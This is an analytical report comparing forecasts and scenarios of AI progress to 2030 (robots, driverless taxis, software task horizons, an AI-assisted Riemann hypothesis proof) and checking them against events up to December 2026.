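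### Robots and vehicles already at work

Driverless taxis are much further ahead than the Tesla trend suggests. By early 2026, Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo reached the reliability it needed by narrowing the task. It limits where its cars operate, maps those areas in detail, and has staff who can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Tesla's FSD is meant to work on almost any road, which is harder, so a forecast based on FSD will underestimate what vehicles can do in chosen areas.

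Waymo also reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched human drivers to the same kinds of road. The distance is long enough to compare injuries but not deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would have had only one or two over that distance.

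The safety evidence for FSD is harder to interpret. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting an application under the European rule for new vehicle technology, combines data from the company's fleet with tests on fixed routes in six major European cities. Tesla concludes that the system is at least as safe as manual driving on various measures, including collision rates. The fleet studies separate results by road type, period, and whether FSD or a person was driving, but Tesla acknowledges that it can't directly separate them by every factor that might matter. If drivers tend to switch FSD on when conditions are easy, the comparison will make FSD look safer than it is.

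More fundamentally, the collision rate measures the software and the driver together, because a person supervises the car throughout. A low rate can justify allowing supervised use, but it gives little indication of what would happen if the driver fell asleep.

The most common robots in paid use are specialised. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most warehouse robots move shelves or parcels around buildings designed for them, which fits both sets of gradual scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues likewise report strong progress in prosthetics, assistive devices and industrial robots, but substantial limits in general-purpose robots.

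The evidence on the deployment of humanoid robots is contradictory. The Government Office for Science writes that humanoids such as Tesla's Optimus are "being deployed broadly". Yet in January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. The office also expects conventional fixed and wheeled robots to dominate in the near term, which is a safer guide than its remark about Optimus. A humanoid shape is an advantage in places built for people, but a warehouse owner who can redesign the floor has little reason to pay for a humanoid robot.

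General-purpose robot models have begun to work in unfamiliar places. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a model called π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company said the robot did not always succeed at the first attempt. This is direct evidence that robots can work outside the places where they trained, and it makes the Simple Robots variant more plausible. But a robot that puts most of the dishes in the sink is still far from reliable enough for a household to leave it alone with a hot stove.

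### What the expert panel expects of vehicles

The median expert on the LEAP panel expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median member of the public expected 12%.

Going from 0.27% to 20% in six years is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings, so the share would have to double roughly once a year. Waymo's rides grew from about 150,000 a week in October 2024 to more than 400,000 in early 2026, doubling about every eleven months. That growth was just fast enough if the total number of ride-hailing trips was fairly steady.

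Keeping up this pace will get harder. The final doubling, from 10% to 20%, would have to add about 37 times as many rides as all driverless taxis provided at the end of 2024. Companies would need more vehicles, depots and chargers, as well as permission from many more cities, and better driving software alone can't supply these. Snow, heavy rain and low fares in small towns could also slow the spread beyond the easiest markets.

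A 20% share is compatible with all three scenarios, so it would not show that AI progress had been rapid, or even moderate. In the panel's slow scenario, cars still cannot drive everywhere in 2030, but taxi companies could reach that share by choosing streets their cars can handle, because ride-hailing is concentrated in large cities. Conversely, a car that could drive anywhere might carry few passengers if regulators had not approved it or if human drivers were cheaper.

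### Could robots catch up quickly?

Some researchers expect AI to automate physical work soon after cognitive work, which they call an industrial explosion. Once AI outperforms human engineers, a company could set vast numbers of agents to work on robot control, hand design and factory layout. In the meantime, people who had lost office jobs could do skilled physical work, with AI watching through a camera and telling them what to do. The world's car factories already make tens of millions of cars a year, and their owners could convert some of the factories to make robots. Eventually robots would do most of the work of making more robots.

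From that point, the number of robots could grow exponentially. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the number doubles every year, or a little over three years if it doubles every four months.

The disagreement is mainly about how long each doubling would take. Sceptics point out that a robot's motors, magnets, bearings and chips each have their own factories and suppliers. Even if robots could assemble other robots in a day, production would be held back if the magnets depended on a mine that takes years to open. Safety approval and liability would also slow sales, particularly for use in homes. Supporters reply that high profits would attract investment and that AI could find substitutes for scarce parts. They also note that factories switched to making weapons within a few years in the Second World War. That precedent is stronger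 evidence for a quick conversion of existing plants than for a doubling every few months, because wartime governments could override many of the usual delays.

Even the optimistic version leaves little time to deploy robots before the end of 2030, because AI in Take-Off begins to outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks only in 2029. If 100,000 capable robots were at work by the end of that year and their number doubled every four months, there would be 800,000 a year later. The American labour force has roughly 170 million people. The rapid scenario's robots, able to fix the plumbing in any home, could therefore exist in laboratories while almost all households still relied on human plumbers.

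## Where the cases agree, where they differ and how they have fared

The fastest scenarios include very different predictions about robots, so labels such as "rapid" are a poor way to match the cases. Comparing what AI can do in 2030 in each case is safer.

### One scale for the main paths

The expert panel and the economists' survey use almost the same three scenarios, so they share rows in this table.

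| Path | Length of software tasks | Direction AI needs from people | Open-ended work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD stall | Hours | Detailed instructions, background and checking | Struggles with anything new | Simple tasks in controlled places |
| OECD slow | Hours to days | Clear tasks, review of important decisions | Weaker than people | Harder tasks, mostly in controlled places |
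| UK slowed | Days | Clear tasks, occasional intervention | Weaker than skilled people | Repetitive tasks in controlled places |
| Panel slow | Eight hours, half the time | Clear tasks of up to an hour | Respectable short stories | Loads a dishwasher in some homes |
| Panel moderate | Up to five days | Projects lasting several days | Publishable novels | Does so in any US home |
| OECD continue | About a month | Goals and limits | Close to people in digital settings, weaker elsewhere | Some complex tasks among people |
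| UK continued | A month or longer | High-level direction | About as good as an average person | Some tasks among people |
| OECD accelerate | Any length | Little | As good as people or better | Complex tasks, but mostly behind people |
| UK taken off | Any length | Little | Better than experts | Complex tasks in many industries |
| Panel rapid | Any freelance job | Little | Prize-winning novels | Better than most people in any home |

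The OECD's "slow", "continue" and "accelerate" paths closely match the British "slowed", "continued" and "taken off" paths, respectively. In both sets, AI masters well-defined digital tasks first and physical work last, and people move from spelling out each task to setting goals.

The OECD's stall path has no counterpart, because it lies below every scenario in the British set of June 2026 and below the panel's slow scenario.

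The panel's moderate scenario has no match in the official sets either. Its programming is close to the OECD's slow path, but its household robots go beyond the OECD's continuing path. The panel's rapid scenario is closest to a variant of the accelerating path that Hobbs and colleagues call artificial general intelligence, in which robots also reach human level. They also describe a superintelligence variant, which resembles the last milestones of *AI 2027*. No scenario from the British set or the panel goes that far.

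One path can also follow another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. Such a future would fit the continuing path for two years but none of the four paths by 2030.

### Why the same label can mean different things

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the scenarios use evidence from different dates. The OECD's stall starts from what AI could do in October 2025. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for European decision-makers, also describes a plateau, but starts from the best models of August 2026. By November 2026 the best agents could complete software tasks about a working week long. If progress had stopped then, the time horizon in 2030 would be about 40 hours, much closer to the 58 hours of the OECD's slow path than to the 4 or 5 hours of its stall.

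The end dates differ too. The appliedAI Institute looks 36 months ahead, to August 2029, while the expert panel will judge its scenarios in December 2030. In the 16 months between those dates, the time horizon would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, and sixteenfold if it doubled every four.

Definitions are a second source of disagreement. The OECD's continuing path extends a seven-month doubling time. The appliedAI Institute defines "continued pace" as roughly the speed of recent years, and its "accelerated pace" includes AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, makes these definitions hard to apply. If that faster pace holds until 2029, two people could agree about every model released and still disagree about whether to call the pace continued or accelerated.

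People also mistake adoption for capability. Many of the panel's forecasts for 2030 concern use. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 15% of adults to turn to AI every day for companionship or emotional support, up from 6%. That could happen with the chatbots of 2025. The appliedAI Institute avoids this confusion by defining its projections only by the speed of technical progress and treating adoption as a consequence. Even in its plateau scenario, companies hire fewer junior staff because existing systems spread. How much junior hiring or office work has changed is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is accelerating or has reached a plateau.

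Clarifying dates and terms would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

### Should a scenario come with a probability?

Neither official set of scenarios gives probabilities, but the appliedAI Institute assigns 5% to a plateau, 50% to continued pace and 45% to accelerated pace. The 5% is compatible with the economists' 39% for slow progress, because AI in their slow scenario is well beyond its 2025 level.

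The best argument for probabilities is that some decisions depend on them. The institute lists 33 policy measures. It recommends 20 on any projection, such as a retraining platform for workers. Another eight make sense unless AI plateaus, including more European computing capacity, and five only if progress accelerates, including emergency taxes to replace lost revenue from wages. Suppose a measure costs c and brings a benefit b, but only if progress accelerates. If p is the probability of acceleration, the measure is worth taking when

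p × b > c

The benefit must be at least 2.2 times the cost if the probability is 45%, and at least 6.7 times if it is 15%. A measure whose benefit would be ten times its cost is worth taking at either probability, but one whose benefit would be three times its cost is worth taking only at 45%. A rough estimate of the probability is often enough, but a planner with no estimate can't decide cases like the second.

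Sarma and colleagues reply that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They add that a bare probability gives officials little help, because it doesn't show whether a policy would change the odds. Conditional forecasts would be more useful for that. Another objection is that a number can seem more solid than the judgement behind it. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. A ministry that read "5%" might still stop planning for a plateau.

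These are good reasons to publish a range instead of a single figure, but weaker reasons to publish no figures at all, because official documents make judgements of likelihood anyway. The Government Office for Science says likelihood is outside its scope, but it also writes that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the office apparently considers that part of the scenario less likely. A reader can't tell whether "expected" means 55% or 95%, and nobody can score the judgement afterwards.

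Scoring the institute's figures may be difficult too. It distinguishes its projections with phrases such as "steady" and "compounding" gains, so people in 2029 may disagree about which one came true. Its probabilities would be much more useful if it also stated what measurement will decide between the projections.

### The cases against events up to December 2026

| Forecast or scenario | What it expected | What had happened | Result so far |
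|---|---|---|---|
| OECD stall path | Software time horizon of about 4 hours in 2030 | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Already exceeded |
| Expert panel on mathematics | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | AI helped to solve one in November 2026 | Happened early |
| Expert panel on driverless taxis | About 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 | Growth on course for 2% to 3% | Behind |
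| *AI 2027* | A detailed timetable | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace by August 2026 | Somewhat behind |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | Highly capable general AI in the "mid-2020s" | Leading models below an employee's standard in an office test | Late |

The OECD's stall path was out of date almost as soon as it was published. METR's 12-hour estimate was for a model released in February 2026, the same month as the paper, and even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the path's limit for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

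AI progress on software tasks has also exceeded the other OECD paths. The paper's formulas put the horizon in November 2026 at about 7 hours if progress slows, 8 if it continues and 9 if it accelerates. The reported figure was about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks, which accounts for some of the difference, but starting the calculation from the revised estimate for GPT-5 still puts the continuing path at only about 13 hours. The original three projections are also so close together that a single year could hardly have shown which path the world was on, even with perfect measurements.

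### A Millennium Prize problem, 14 years early

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

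Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof-checking programs written in different languages accepted the result.

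The panel's event had arguably happened even earlier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The median expert's 60% was on the right side of a half, but that doesn't mean the panel foresaw what happened. If the chance was the same in each of the 15 years to 2040, call it q, then

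1 − (1 − q)^15 = 0.6

which gives a q of about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% by 2040, or about 2% a year, and another quarter gave more than 81%, or at least 10% a year. Most of them probably expected AI to improve over time, and so thought the early years less likely than this. Two solutions in the year after Murphy and colleagues published the forecast would have surprised nearly all of them.

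The proof is strong evidence about mathematics and much weaker evidence about agents in general. On the OECD's stall path, AI can do only some university-level mathematics, which the proof contradicts. But Hobbs and colleagues also describe a variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI improves at mathematics and coding, but the gains don't carry over to other work and it can't combine tasks to reach larger goals. A proof that computers can check fits that variant well. Alpöge also worked with the model, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do such research alone.

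### Where progress has been slower

Driverless taxis are growing quickly, but not quickly enough to meet the panel's forecast for 2027. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts of driverless taxis' share of American ride-hailing trips that year into one distribution. Its median is 7.1%, and half of the distribution lies between 2.7% and 20.1%. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to double about every seven and a half months to reach 7.1% by the end of 2027. If it doubled about every eleven months, Waymo's recent rate, it would reach about 2.6%, just below the 2.7% at the bottom of that range. This calculation leaves out other companies and assumes the total number of trips stays constant. The forecast for 2030 requires slower growth and is still within reach.

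*AI 2027* has also run ahead of events on its authors' own measures, though less so in August than when they first graded it.

Company leaders have been the most optimistic forecasters. The appliedAI Institute gives the "mid-2020s" as Sam Altman's estimate for highly capable, general-purpose AI. Whether that forecast has come true is debatable, because "highly capable" is vague and today's models are exceptionally good at mathematics and coding. But in November 2026, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee across a set of ordinary office and research tasks. Other leaders' dates fall between 2026 and 2030, so most of their forecasts can't be judged yet.

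### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasts of AI's test results have mostly been too low. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The expert panel's late-2025 forecast for a hard programming test was also too low.

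Forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier too. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. By 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus for the arrival of general AI had gone from about 50 years away to about five.

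Revisions like these suggest a bias, though they do not prove that the earlier dates were wrong, because the machines in question do not exist yet. A forecaster who makes good use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, since anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now. One large revision could be due to a real surprise, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but repeated revisions in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Not everyone has moved steadily earlier. The *AI 2027* team pushed its dates back in 2025 before bringing them forward in 2026.

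Forecasts of scores on verifiable tasks have tended to be too low, perhaps because developers work hard to raise those scores. Forecasts of driverless cars and general-purpose AI have more often overestimated progress, which in those areas depends on regulation, hardware, reliability and judgement as well as on better models. Adjusting every AI forecast by the same amount would therefore make some of them less accurate.

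The record is also too short to support a precise correction because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks settled forecasts. The existing cases are not independent either, because the same advances in reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming. Four forecasts that were too low may therefore largely reflect one mistake.

### What early hits and misses can show about 2030

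Early results make forecasters look too cautious, even if they are not, because a forecast that something will happen by a deadline can be settled early only if the event happens. Someone who gave a 60% chance of a mathematical breakthrough by 2040 could learn in 2026 that it had happened, but would have to wait until 2040 to learn that it hadn't. A list of settled forecasts drawn up in 2026 will therefore contain too many early successes. Forecasts of a figure for a set date, such as the share of taxi trips in 2027, are a fairer test.

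A result also says something about 2030 only if it is more likely on some paths than on others. Take the economists' probabilities of 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14% for rapid. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an early solution to a Millennium Prize problem is twice as likely in a moderate world as in a slow one, and three times as likely in a rapid one. Multiplying each probability by its weight and rescaling gives

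| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| After one solution | 22% | 54% | 24% |
| After two, if they were independent | 11% | 54% | 36% |

One solution would considerably raise the chance of rapid progress but still leave it well below 50%. The last row counts the Riemann and Navier–Stokes results separately, but both reflect how good AI had become at mathematics in 2026, so their combined effect is probably closer to that of one result.

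Some future results would distinguish the paths better. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners choose in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as agents completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Agents were already close to the first by November 2026, and they reach it by 2030 on half of the ten main paths. The second would be much stronger evidence for a rapid scenario. A model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including on tasks that take judgement, would be far more informative about the gap between verifiable and open-ended work than another famous proof, which would add little.
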